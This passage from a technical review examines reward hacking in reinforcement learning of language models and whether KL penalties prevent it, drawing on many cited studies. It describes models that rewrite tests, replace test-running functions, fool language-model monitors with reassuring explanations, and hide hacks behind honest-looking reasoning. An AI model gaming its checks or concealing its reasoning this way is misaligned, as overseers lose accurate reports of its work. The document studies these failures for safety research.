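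The pattern held across five model configurations with up to 8 billion parameters. On average, the plain verifier reward lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96, while quality was 4.59 with CALIF, which also raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 percent. On three other benchmarks that graded responses against detailed criteria, CALIF improved on the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the plain reward did so in 14.

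CALIF works where the KL penalty does poorly because it separates the request from the constraint, which provides evidence about the part of the task that the verifier ignores. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model's behaviour on the whole prompt, without separating the two. The label-swapping proof leaves out the kind of information about the prompt that CALIF uses.

### Flat errors and hidden information

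These assumptions are weakest for programming. A correct solution to the earlier coding task removes repeated numbers before sorting, and the hack only sorts. The two programs may differ by a single function call, so the true reward changes abruptly between similar responses, while the proxy gives both a score of 1. Gradient regularization assumes the reverse. Here the error lies in a region where the proxy reward is flat, so the penalty does not push training away from it.

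Ackermann and colleagues accept that the true reward in reasoning may not be smooth, and warn that their method could cause hacking if the proxy has flat but wrong optima. They did not see such hacking in their experiments, but none of those experiments used a test suite with gaps. In the simulation by Moya and colleagues, a similar penalty on the reward gradient helped or harmed depending on which accepted responses were labelled correct.

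Each method brings in information or an assumption that the verifier's verdicts do not supply, and a test suite limits how useful it is.

| Method | What it adds to the verdicts | Difficulty with a test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization | Similar responses deserve similar rewards | Nearly identical programs can differ in correctness |
| SignCert-PO | The reward model's internal features | A test suite has no such features |
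| Chi-squared penalty | The correlation between proxy and true reward on reference responses | Someone must check which accepted programs are correct |
| CALIF | The reference model's likelihood for the request alone | An ordinary wrong program can also be likely |

Choosing a method's settings can also bring in information about the true reward. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by win rate under the gold reward model, which stood in for the true reward. A developer who wanted to tune SignCert-PO in the same way would need reliable judgements of the policy's responses, and could also use them to choose a stopping point.

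These experiments also used small models, with at most 3 billion parameters for gradient regularization, 6.9 billion for SignCert-PO and 8 billion for CALIF. A larger policy may find exploits that a small one would never sample. None of the three studies trained a coding agent.

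## Whether the reference model already contains the exploit

Defenders of the KL penalty rely on the premise that the reference model seldom hacks, but its hacking rate matters less than its ratio of hacks to successes. A model that hacks once in a hundred responses is a fairly safe reference on a problem it can often solve, but a bad one on a problem it almost never solves.

### The hack share at the penalized optimum

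With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the penalized optimum derived earlier multiplies the reference probability of every accepted response by the same factor, e^(1/β), and divides it by the normalizing constant *Z*. If *H* and *C* are the reference model's total probabilities of a hack and of a correct accepted response on a given prompt, the hack share at the optimum is

$$\frac{H\,e^{1/\beta}/Z}{(H+C)\,e^{1/\beta}/Z}=\frac{H}{H+C}$$

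The factor cancels, which removes β. Li and colleagues describe training as a filter. The strength of the penalty determines how often the policy passes, but the mix of passing responses comes from the reference model.

Suppose the reference model hacks in 1 percent of its responses to each of two problems. It solves the easier problem in 10 percent of its responses and the harder one in 0.01 percent. The hack share, meaning hacks as a fraction of hacks and correct solutions combined, is 1/11, or 9 percent, on the easier problem and 1/1.01, or 99 percent, on the harder one. The table gives the probability of each outcome at the optimum.

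| Outcome | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, correct | 10% | 23% | 71% | 91% |
| Easier problem, hack | 1% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Harder problem, correct | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Harder problem, hack | 1% | 2.7% | 22% | 99% |

Weakening the KL penalty produces mostly correct answers on the easier problem but almost only hacks on the harder one, and no value of its coefficient β works well on both.

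The result holds for each prompt separately, but the hack share across many prompts can still change. In the reference model, the two prompts together have a hack share of 17 percent, because most of the accepted responses come from the easier problem. At β = 0.1 the policy almost always passes on both, and the combined share rises to 54 percent. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would raise the hack share in their experiment by at most 5.7 percentage points. A rising hack share during training therefore doesn't prove that training favours hacks over correct solutions to the same problem.

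A fall in correctness is better evidence that the policy is not at the penalized optimum. At that optimum, every accepted response is at least as probable as it was in the reference model, so the true reward cannot be lower than its starting value.

### How prompts affect one another

Real training departs from the optimum for two reasons. First, gradient updates favour whichever accepted response is already more common, as the comparison between a penalty and early stopping showed. Second, a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its responses to the others.

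Suppose a model tends to give the same wrong answer to many different prompts, and the verifier accepts it on some of them. Before normalization, the answer's advantage is 1 minus the pass rate where it is accepted and the negative of the pass rate where it is rejected, so training raises its probability on some prompts and lowers it on others. If the parameters are shared across prompts, these updates add together.

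With 64 prompts, a pass rate of 50 percent and a wrong answer that is equally likely on every prompt, rewarding that answer on 16 prompts gives 16 × 0.5 = 8 units of upward push and 48 × 0.5 = 24 units of downward push. The answer becomes rarer even on the prompts where it is rewarded. If it is rewarded on 48 prompts instead, the two amounts swap and the answer becomes more common. At a pass rate of 90 percent, however, rewarding it on the same 48 prompts gives only 48 × 0.1 = 4.8 units of upward push, against 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 units of downward push from the other 16. A hack can therefore grow early in training and shrink later as the pass rate rises.

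Li and colleagues derive a more general version that weights each prompt by how likely the model is to give the wrong answer and how strongly an update on that prompt affects other prompts. Under simplifying assumptions, the wrong answer becomes more likely when the accepting prompts' share of the total weight exceeds the pass rate. They caution that the formula describes only one of several effects of similar size, so it indicates a direction but does not predict the exact point at which suppression turns into growth.

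### The multiplication experiment

To test this, Li and colleagues used a task small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplied two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answered with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from 1 to all 64, while keeping the number of verifier errors fixed.

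The researchers first trained the model on examples that included 3 percent hacks. Its accuracy was then 44 percent, and its hack share, averaged over prompts, was about 13 percent. When each wrong string worked on only one prompt, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty cut the hack share to 2.5 percent and raised accuracy to 97 percent. When one string worked on every prompt, the hack share ended at an average of 16 percent, with a standard error of 5 points, and accuracy reached 84 percent. The hack share fell below its starting value in five of these ten runs, so the results are clearer evidence that training failed to suppress hacks reliably than that it increased them.

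The learning rate made the growth plain. The table gives the average change in hack share, in percentage points.

| Training method | Wrong string accepted on 1 prompt | Accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam optimizer, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam optimizer, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with groups of 8 | −10.3 | +66.3 |

When all 64 prompts accepted the string, the verifier's reward was practically the same at both Adam learning rates, so a developer who saw only that reward would have had no reason to prefer the smaller rate. At larger rates, even the hacks that worked on one prompt grew in all ten runs, and accuracy in that condition fell to 28 percent at a rate of 0.01. At every rate where training converged, the final hack share was higher when more prompts accepted the same string.

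When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, with separate parameters, the hack share no longer depended on how many prompts accepted the string. With the string accepted everywhere, the copies reduced the hack share by 9 points and reached 96 percent accuracy. Because the architecture and starting point were the same, this is strong evidence that sharing parameters caused the dependence.

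The distinction also affects which verifier errors are worth fixing. In another test, the verifier accepted one wrong string that was the same on every prompt and another that varied by prompt. Removing either kind eliminated 64 errors, so the two repairs were equal by error count. However, accuracy was 99 percent with the shared string removed and 91 percent with the varying strings removed. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

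### What the KL penalty did in that experiment

A KL penalty pulls the policy's hack share back towards the reference model's, whether training would otherwise have raised or lowered it. The penalty was harmful for hacks that worked on one prompt. With β at 0.3, the hack share stayed where it began instead of falling by 10.4 points, and accuracy dropped from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

Of this loss, 5 points are the ordinary effect of a strong penalty, because a β of 0.3 multiplies the odds of passing by only 28 and some responses still fail. Unpenalized training had gained the other 11 points by suppressing hacks. If the hack share instead stays at about 13 percent, accuracy cannot exceed about 87 percent even when every response passes. Neither defenders nor sceptics of the penalty describe such a case, in which stronger optimization makes the policy more honest and the penalty prevents that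 improvement.

By the same reasoning, a KL penalty should help where training would spread a hack that works everywhere. Its value depends on whether the reference model's mix of hacks and correct answers is better than the mix training would reach without the penalty. If a developer resets the reference model after a hack has spread, the penalty then preserves the hack's new, higher share.

The setting is far from a reasoning model, since responses were two digits long and the researchers planted the hacks in advance. In a real language model, the shared error would more often be a habit, such as ignoring edge cases, than an identical string. Li and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis about larger models and have not tested it on them.

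### Evidence that training inherits hacks

Experiments on language models disagree about whether training merely keeps the hacks a model already had or makes them more common. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with deliberately corrupted test results. In their main experiment, for each prompt, they inverted the results of all the responses with a fixed probability. At probabilities up to 20 percent, the average validation score stayed within 1 point of the score from training on clean results, though the 95 percent interval at 20 percent ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

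Training tolerates this corruption because the average advantage still points the right way. Inverting a group's scores reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens 20 percent of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its correct value. But the corruption is redrawn each time the model is given a prompt, so no particular wrong program earns a reward reliably. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". When they replaced the tests with a judge model, which can make the same mistake repeatedly, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the judges also differed in how many errors they made.

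Zhang provides the more relevant evidence, because the errors there came from MBPP's own tests. Two groups of runs, both with a β of zero, differed only in whether the reward came from the original tests or the much larger extended suite. After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on unseen tasks, and a prespecified analysis ruled out a loss of 1.5 points or more.

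The share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests barely changed during training, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter to 15.2 percent in the last, even though training had plenty of opportunity to spread the hacks. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. Runs of 800 steps on two other models showed no growth in the share either, although for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

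Zhang also looked for the wrong outputs in the models before this training. Of 11 that persisted through training, 9 had been at least as common among the original models' accepted programs. A check before training sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed only the original tests. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

This is close to what the optimum predicts, even though no penalty enforced it. But the policy may not have moved far. Accuracy on unseen MBPP tasks rose by less than 3 points in both groups of runs, and training that teaches a model little will leave its hack share mostly unchanged. The results also don't fully fit the sharing account. Each of these hacks works on its own task, so they should have become rarer, but they mostly did not.

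### Evidence that training amplifies hacks

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task with an easily learned hack. The model receives two files, one where it must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number and one that tests the answer. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the model really solved the puzzle.

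Six of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning did not learn to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but this common precaution could not remove hacks, which made up about 1.2 percent of the examples (fewer than 200). Two of the models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, went on to hack in more than 96 percent of their final responses, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero.

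The examples also affected how the models cheated. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had seen them rewrote the test in almost every hack, while a 3-billion-parameter one that had learned to hack without them changed the target. In another experiment with a fixed set of 2,000 examples, raising the share of hacks from 5 to 10 percent made three small models start hacking sooner.

The growth from 1 percent to 96 percent is, by itself, consistent with inheritance. If a model cannot solve a puzzle, its hack share on that puzzle is already close to 100 percent, and the penalized optimum would make a rare hack the usual response. But Khalifa and colleagues report that some models stopped producing correct solutions they could produce before. This would not happen at the penalized optimum, so training made the mix of hacks and correct solutions worse in those models.

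The experiment also shows a weakness in the usual choice of reference model. A KL penalty normally measures distance from the fine-tuned model, which here has already learned the hack. A copy from before fine-tuning would be a better reference in this respect, but the penalty would then also discourage everything useful that the model learned from the examples.

A hack can also grow without planted examples. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that explains the direction, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". One verifier checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name passes. The other renames the trains first, so such a list fails but a real rule is unaffected.

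Helff and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model once with each verifier, for about 500 steps. With renaming, the two scores stayed close throughout. With the weaker verifier, they diverged at around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The score on renamed trains levelled off but did not fall, which is compatible with a filter. The released 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model solves at most 1 percent of the harder half of these tasks. If the starting model was similar and listed the trains in even one response in a thousand on tasks it never solved, its hack share on those tasks was already 100 percent. Helff and colleagues did not measure how often the starting model listed the trains.

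They also tested finished models on 1,000 tasks and concluded that such shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The smallest GPT-5 model used them on 368 tasks, and the models without RLVR never did. But two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR never used them either, and the researchers only presumed which of OpenAI's models had received RLVR. A version of the larger Olmo model with longer RLVR training used them on 13 tasks, which is more direct evidence that continued training matters.

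In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured how the outcome depends on the starting model. They trained models to add and subtract decimals with a verifier that accepted every correct answer and also any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound calculations, and accuracy improved, but less than with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and then make up its output, and accuracy fell from about 20 percent to almost zero, which is another outcome the penalized optimum excludes.

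The researchers then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases, measuring how often the starting model used each one and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. Phrases that were common at the start and associated with wrong answers led to collapse. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers mostly faded harmlessly. Rare phrases associated with correct answers could still spread, because training reinforced them along with the answers, and accuracy then levelled off early.

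These results support a qualified form of the defenders' premise, since the harmful hacks that failed to spread were the ones the starting model seldom produced. They also show that a verifier's error rate is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting near misses in only one direction halved the verifier's errors but led to worse accuracy.

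### Where the experiments differ

| Experiment | Where the same hack works | How common it was before training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, random errors | Nowhere reliably | Not applicable | Little loss up to 20 percent corruption |
| Zhang | Mostly on one task | About 15 percent of accepted programs | No growth |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Every puzzle | 1.2 percent of the worked examples | Hacks in over 96 percent of responses from two models |
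| Helff and colleagues | Every task | Not measured | Growing gap after about step 250 |
| Egashira and colleagues, chosen phrases | Every problem | Varied by phrase | Early levelling off, collapse or no effect |

The hacks that spread were ones the verifier accepted on every prompt. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that the two sides have been studying opposite ends of the same scale. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, copying the hint also worked on every prompt, and it took over within 20 rounds. A hack that works on every prompt is also easier to learn for a simpler reason, since each success is practice for the next prompt. The experiments also differ in model, task and amount of training, and none varied how widely a hack worked while keeping the rest fixed in a full-sized language model.

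Developers can test for this by sampling from the reference model before training and examining what the verifier accepts. Zhang's 16 samples per task were enough to find most of the problems. Sampling is less useful for hacks as rare as one in a million, which are the subject of two theoretical arguments.

### When the reward has no upper limit

Staying close to the reference model can fail to prevent reward exploitation if rare responses receive enormous scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a score above *t* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*.

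Suppose a policy gives probability 10/*t* to responses that score above *t*, which raises its average reward by about 10. The table shows the divergence this requires under two assumptions about how rare such scores are in the reference model.

| Score threshold *t* | Heavy tail, probability 1/*t*² | Light tail, probability e^(−*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 nats | 10.0 nats |

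With the heavy tail, the policy can reach ever more extreme scores with ever smaller KL divergence. In the second row it changes only one response in 100,000, so if the extreme scores are errors, the true reward hardly improves. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. The same paper proves that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit, provided the true reward is unbounded.

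The reward models the paper tested appeared to be light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense found text so improbable that using it in 1 percent of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

A verifier that gives 0 or 1 does not meet the theorem's condition, and the paper notes that this is true of any bounded reward. Raising a hack's probability by 1 percentage point can add at most 0.01 to the average score, so a hack has to become common before it raises the average much. A developer who rewards programs for their measured speed would lose this protection unless the score had a cap, because a program that tampers with the timer could appear a million times faster. Even a capped reward does not rule out ordinary hacks like the one on the harder problem above, which took over at β = 0.1 with a reward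 of only 1.

### When the reference model is an imitator

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell raise a different problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). A reference model is usually trained to predict what people would write. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from doing what a trusted person would never do, but it only compares the policy with a prediction of that person. In an unfamiliar situation, the person's behaviour is hard to predict, so a careful predictor gives some probability to bad behaviour that the person would have ruled out.

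The formal model uses an idealized Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable explanation of the trusted person's past actions and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−*n*), where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. The KL constraint applies to the worst case over everything the agent might observe.

A KL penalty toward a model that imitates a person can be too permissive. Two explanations, "acts as this person does" and "acts as this person does until an unprecedented event, then follows some simple harmful plan", fit the person's past behaviour equally well, because the event has not yet happened. If the second takes 10 more bits to express, the imitator gives it about a thousandth of the weight of the first. A policy that adopts the harmful plan then has a divergence of only about 7 nats from the imitator, however many actions the plan involves. Its divergence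 from the person would be infinite, because the person would never follow the plan. More examples of the person's ordinary behaviour would not help, since both explanations predict them equally well.

Because a language model is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, it could give an unfamiliar hack a higher or lower probability than this argument implies. The two models that learned to hack in *Countdown-Code* without any planted examples must have given the hack enough probability to sample it at least occasionally. So when a test environment is unlike anything in the model's training data, a developer cannot assume that a hack is rare in the reference model just because careful programmers would not write it.

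## What happens when the loophole is open and the penalty is varied

If the optimum formula is a fair guide, a weak KL penalty should slow hacking without preventing it. Researchers can check this by leaving a known loophole in a coding task, training the same model with different values of β and counting the hacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has come closest to running this experiment.

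### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to hack its coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Because Anthropic's models and environments are private, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at UK AISI rebuilt the study with open models and environments (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They trained two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion.

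The problems were competitive programming tasks from CodeContests, filtered until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them. The verifier had three known weaknesses, each of which let a submission make the tests report success regardless of what the program did. The reward for passing the tests was four times the reward for putting the reasoning in the right format. The training objective was DAPO's, with a KL penalty added back.

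In the main experiment, the system prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them. The researchers ran each model with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to hack for most of these values. The exceptions were one run of the 32B Olmo model, which learned to hack and then stopped, and the larger GPT-OSS model, which did not hack consistently.

The first exception may reflect unstable training rather than protection by the penalty. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern.

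A wider sweep on the 32B Olmo model added a β of 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the weaknesses. Hacking appeared sooner and more consistently at lower β. Further runs with the 7B model kept β at 0.02 and varied the system prompt. The model learned to hack under all six prompts, including one that told it not to hack and one that called hacking misaligned.

These results fit the optimum formula. With a reward of 1 for passing, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of passing by e^10, or about 22,000. On a problem the model cannot solve, a hack that starts with a probability of one in a thousand would end at 96 percent. Lower values of β weaken the penalty further, as does averaging it over tokens. The formula therefore predicts no protection against such a hack at any of the tested values. The sweep shows that penalties of the usual size fail, but not whether a much stronger one would work.

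### Hacks behind honest-looking reasoning

With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, the 7B Olmo model hacked about as often as it did without one, but its written reasoning more often described a real attempt to solve the problem. The hack then appeared in the code without explanation, even though the system prompt required the model to keep its reasoning faithful to its output. Golechha and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 32B model, but they had only one pair of runs for each model and did not claim that the penalty was the cause.

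The same UK AISI team tested this in a June 2026 follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning). The team again used problems that the models solved less than 2 percent of the time. A language model judged whether the reasoning in each response matched the code. The researchers trained the 32B Olmo model with and without the KL penalty, using three random seeds, and its reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty.

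UK AISI also ran Qwen-2.5-32B once without the KL penalty and once with it. The model's reasoning was unfaithful in about 70 percent of cases without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it. Since unfaithful reasoning was common even without the penalty, the penalty cannot be the only cause. UK AISI suspects that Qwen's earlier training included many examples of correct reasoning on similar problems, so the model produces that kind of text by default.

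Other experiments also suggest that factors besides the penalty affect whether models conceal their hacks. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models on hard CodeContests problems with a similar set of weaknesses. In one setting, the models had learned about the weaknesses from documents and were trained with β = 0.01. Two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30 percent of their hacks in their reasoning, while a Llama and a Gemma model did so almost every time. In the other setting, a prompt described the weaknesses and there was no KL penalty, but the models still often concealed the hack in their reasoning when the prompt discouraged hacking.

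The effect matters because developers may read a model's reasoning to check whether it is hacking. It also weakens the defenders' argument that a penalty keeps text legible, because the reasoning in these runs was legible but no longer described what the model was doing.

### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

The verifier scores only the code, but the KL penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. UK AISI describes the penalty as an implicit reward for each token, which in its simplest form is the usual log-ratio penalty with its sign reversed.

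Suppose β is 0.02 and the reasoning turns to the hack with a word that has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model. If the word's probability under the policy is 0.5, its implicit reward is −0.02 × log 500, or about −0.12. A word with a probability of 0.5 under both models has an implicit reward of zero.

The proposed mechanism then has four steps:

1. The policy learns to hack, perhaps after reasoning about it openly.
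2. Once it can produce the hack without writing about it first, the description no longer helps it pass.
3. The penalty still makes that description slightly costly, while the reference model's usual reasoning costs nothing.
4. The reasoning drifts back towards an ordinary attempt at the problem. The code keeps the hack, because the reward for passing far exceeds the penalty on it.

This would explain how a weak penalty can have a large effect. At a β of 0.02, the KL term made up only about 2 to 3 percent of the total loss, which is too little to compete with the reward for passing. But once the hack works without an explanation, nothing opposes the penalty's effect on the reasoning.

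The mechanism requires a hack simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. To see how common such hacks are, UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several sets of tasks with known exploits and did not let the models reason first. The models could almost always find the exploit. A hack that required long planning should behave differently, because the reward for passing would also reinforce the reasoning that led to it.

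Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, so pressure on the reasoning tokens explains a good part of the effect but not all of it. An alternative explanation is that the model memorizes three tricks that work everywhere and no longer needs to reason about them. The unpenalized Olmo runs are evidence against this being the full explanation, since the models learned the same tricks and the tricks still appeared in their reasoning.

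In a second test, the KL penalty stayed on all tokens, but the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning did not match the code, while a successful hack earned 4. The reasoning became almost completely faithful, but the model kept hacking. UK AISI is wary of recommending this method because a policy trained against a judge of faithfulness may learn to satisfy the judge instead of reasoning faithfully.

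The placement of the penalty may also matter. These runs put it in the loss, as GRPO does, where each token's penalty acts only on the probability of that token. A penalty on the whole response would also depend on how unlikely the code is after the reasoning. Suppose the reference model describes a hack in its reasoning in 1 percent of responses, and half of those responses go on to hack. Suppose also that when its reasoning looks honest, the model hacks once in 10,000 responses. The table shows the divergence from the reference model for a policy that always describes the hack and then carries it out, and for one that always hacks after honest-looking reasoning.

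| Policy | Reasoning alone | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the hack, then hacks | 4.6 nats | 5.3 nats |
| Honest-looking reasoning, then hacks | 0.01 nats | 9.2 nats |

The whole-response penalty favours hacking openly, while the pull on the reasoning tokens favours hiding the hack. If this is right, moving the penalty from the loss to the reward should make the reasoning more faithful. UK AISI's experiments did not test this inference from the objective.

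### Faithful reasoning and wider misalignment

Models that hacked with faithful reasoning showed about three times as much misalignment in UK AISI's other tests as models that hid the hack. These tests included whether a model would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The rate was higher both without a KL penalty and with a penalty plus the reward for faithfulness, so it seems to depend on the content of the reasoning rather than the penalty. The researchers suggest that a model may generalize from breaking a rule when it reasons openly about doing so, but not when it repeats a memorized trick.

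Another explanation is that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that does not reason openly about its goals, as Golechha and colleagues had warned. The tests could then find less of it in the models with unfaithful reasoning even if those models were as misaligned as the others.

Results from other runs are mixed. In the original replication, the 7B Olmo model had an average misalignment score of 4.0 percent without a penalty and 4.3 percent at a β of 0.02, although its reasoning was less faithful with the penalty. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), trained GPT-OSS 120B without a KL penalty, and the model often wrote "let's cheat" before it hacked. They found almost no misalignment outside tasks with a reward to exploit, so open reasoning about hacks is not enough to produce wider misalignment.

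UK AISI calls its work preliminary. The evidence comes from three seeds of one model and one seed of another, and the three exploits were easy and worked on every problem. It is unknown whether the largest commercial developers use a KL penalty in this kind of training. The team notes that open pipelines such as DeepSeek's and Kimi's include one or a close equivalent. It argues that a company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning should also disclose any KL penalty it uses.

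### Hacking in other models

Several other groups have trained models with open loopholes but did not vary β by itself. Their experiments help show whether hacking depends on the details of UK AISI's set-up.

Yudelson and Ivanov also trained Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, and used no KL penalty for either model. Unlike the UK AISI team, they gave no hints about the loopholes and trained on many environments with different weaknesses, in an order meant to encourage exploration. Both models reliably learned to hack, and the hacks partly carried over to new environments. There, a model often tried the first exploit it came up with and gave up if that failed.

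Kimi K2.5 was harder to train, and it never found the hack in one of the environments. Its output also never included an explicit statement that it would cheat, even though no penalty discouraged such statements. This is further evidence that models differ in how openly they reason about hacks for reasons unrelated to the KL penalty.

Hu and colleagues trained four models in two settings, and all four learned to hack in both. In the first setting, the prompt described the weaknesses and there was no KL penalty. The pass rate rose over 500 training steps, while the pass rate under a stricter check stayed near zero. Instructions not to hack delayed and reduced hacking but did not stop it. In the second setting, the models learned about the weaknesses from documents, and β was 0.01. The smallest Qwen model hacked later and less often in this setting. The two settings differ in too many ways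 for the comparison to isolate the effect of β.

A fourth set of experiments used a smaller model and no hints. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. The loophole let a submission replace the function that ran the tests. In an earlier version of this environment, hacks and attempted hacks made up 0.09 percent of the model's responses before training. In every run, the model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in 79 percent of test responses. In another 14 percent, they solved the problem correctly but also tried to override the tests.

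Wong and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, and the model still learned to hack. They varied the monitor and the mix of problems but not β. The monitors, which penalized responses that looked like hacks, often failed as well. When the monitor was a language model that read the response, the policy learned to add explanations and printed test results that made a hack look harmless.

The low starting rate gives a way to estimate how strong the penalty would have to be. If the model cannot solve a problem, starts with a 0.0009 probability of hacking it, and receives a reward of 1 for passing, the optimum formula requires a β of about 0.21 on the divergence of the whole response to keep the hack below 10 percent. If the penalty is averaged over 500 tokens, the equivalent β is about 100. This estimate is rough because GRPO also rescales the rewards, but it is thousands of times larger than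 the values UK AISI tested.

### When hacking does not appear

A model may fail to hack even without a penalty. In a second part of their replication, with β set to zero, Golechha and colleagues removed the descriptions of the weaknesses from the prompt and instead trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them. In further runs, they accidentally combined the documents with the original prompt.

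| Source of knowledge about the weaknesses | Olmo 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Learned to hack at most values of β | Learned to hack, but 120B was inconsistent |
| Documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The documents taught the models about the exploits, which the models mentioned in 25 to 30 percent of their answers to general questions about reward hacking. But before reinforcement learning, the models almost never used an exploit unless something in the prompt encouraged it. The GPT-OSS models in the second row never hacked during reinforcement learning either, even though the researchers had adjusted the training settings to encourage exploration. If these runs had included a KL penalty, it would have been easy to credit the penalty with preventing the hacks.

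EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran into the same difficulty. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and used them to train Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure verifiers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests had missed.

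EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked successfully about 25 percent of the time, and Qwen less than 5 percent. The group concludes that Qwen3 models do not readily develop a general tendency to use the exploits they know.

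This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, learned to hack within 100 steps. The most likely explanation is that Wong and colleagues' loophole was the same on every problem, whereas in EleutherAI's set a trick that worked on one problem usually failed on another. Li and colleagues found the same contrast in their multiplication experiment, but nobody has tested this explanation by giving one Qwen3 model both kinds of loophole.

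### A penalty against overconfidence

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without a KL penalty under a clearly flawed reward in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to write code without testing its programs. The reward was the model's own confidence in its response, measured in four ways. One measure, self-certainty, is higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

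Confidence is a useful proxy at first because the model tends to assign higher confidence to correct programs. But a policy can also raise its confidence by writing short or repetitive text. By step 100, average response length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or less under all four measures, and most of the reasoning had disappeared.

The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench programming problems solved, with β at 0 and 0.005.

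| Confidence measure | Peak, β = 0 | End, β = 0 | Peak, β = 0.005 | End, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
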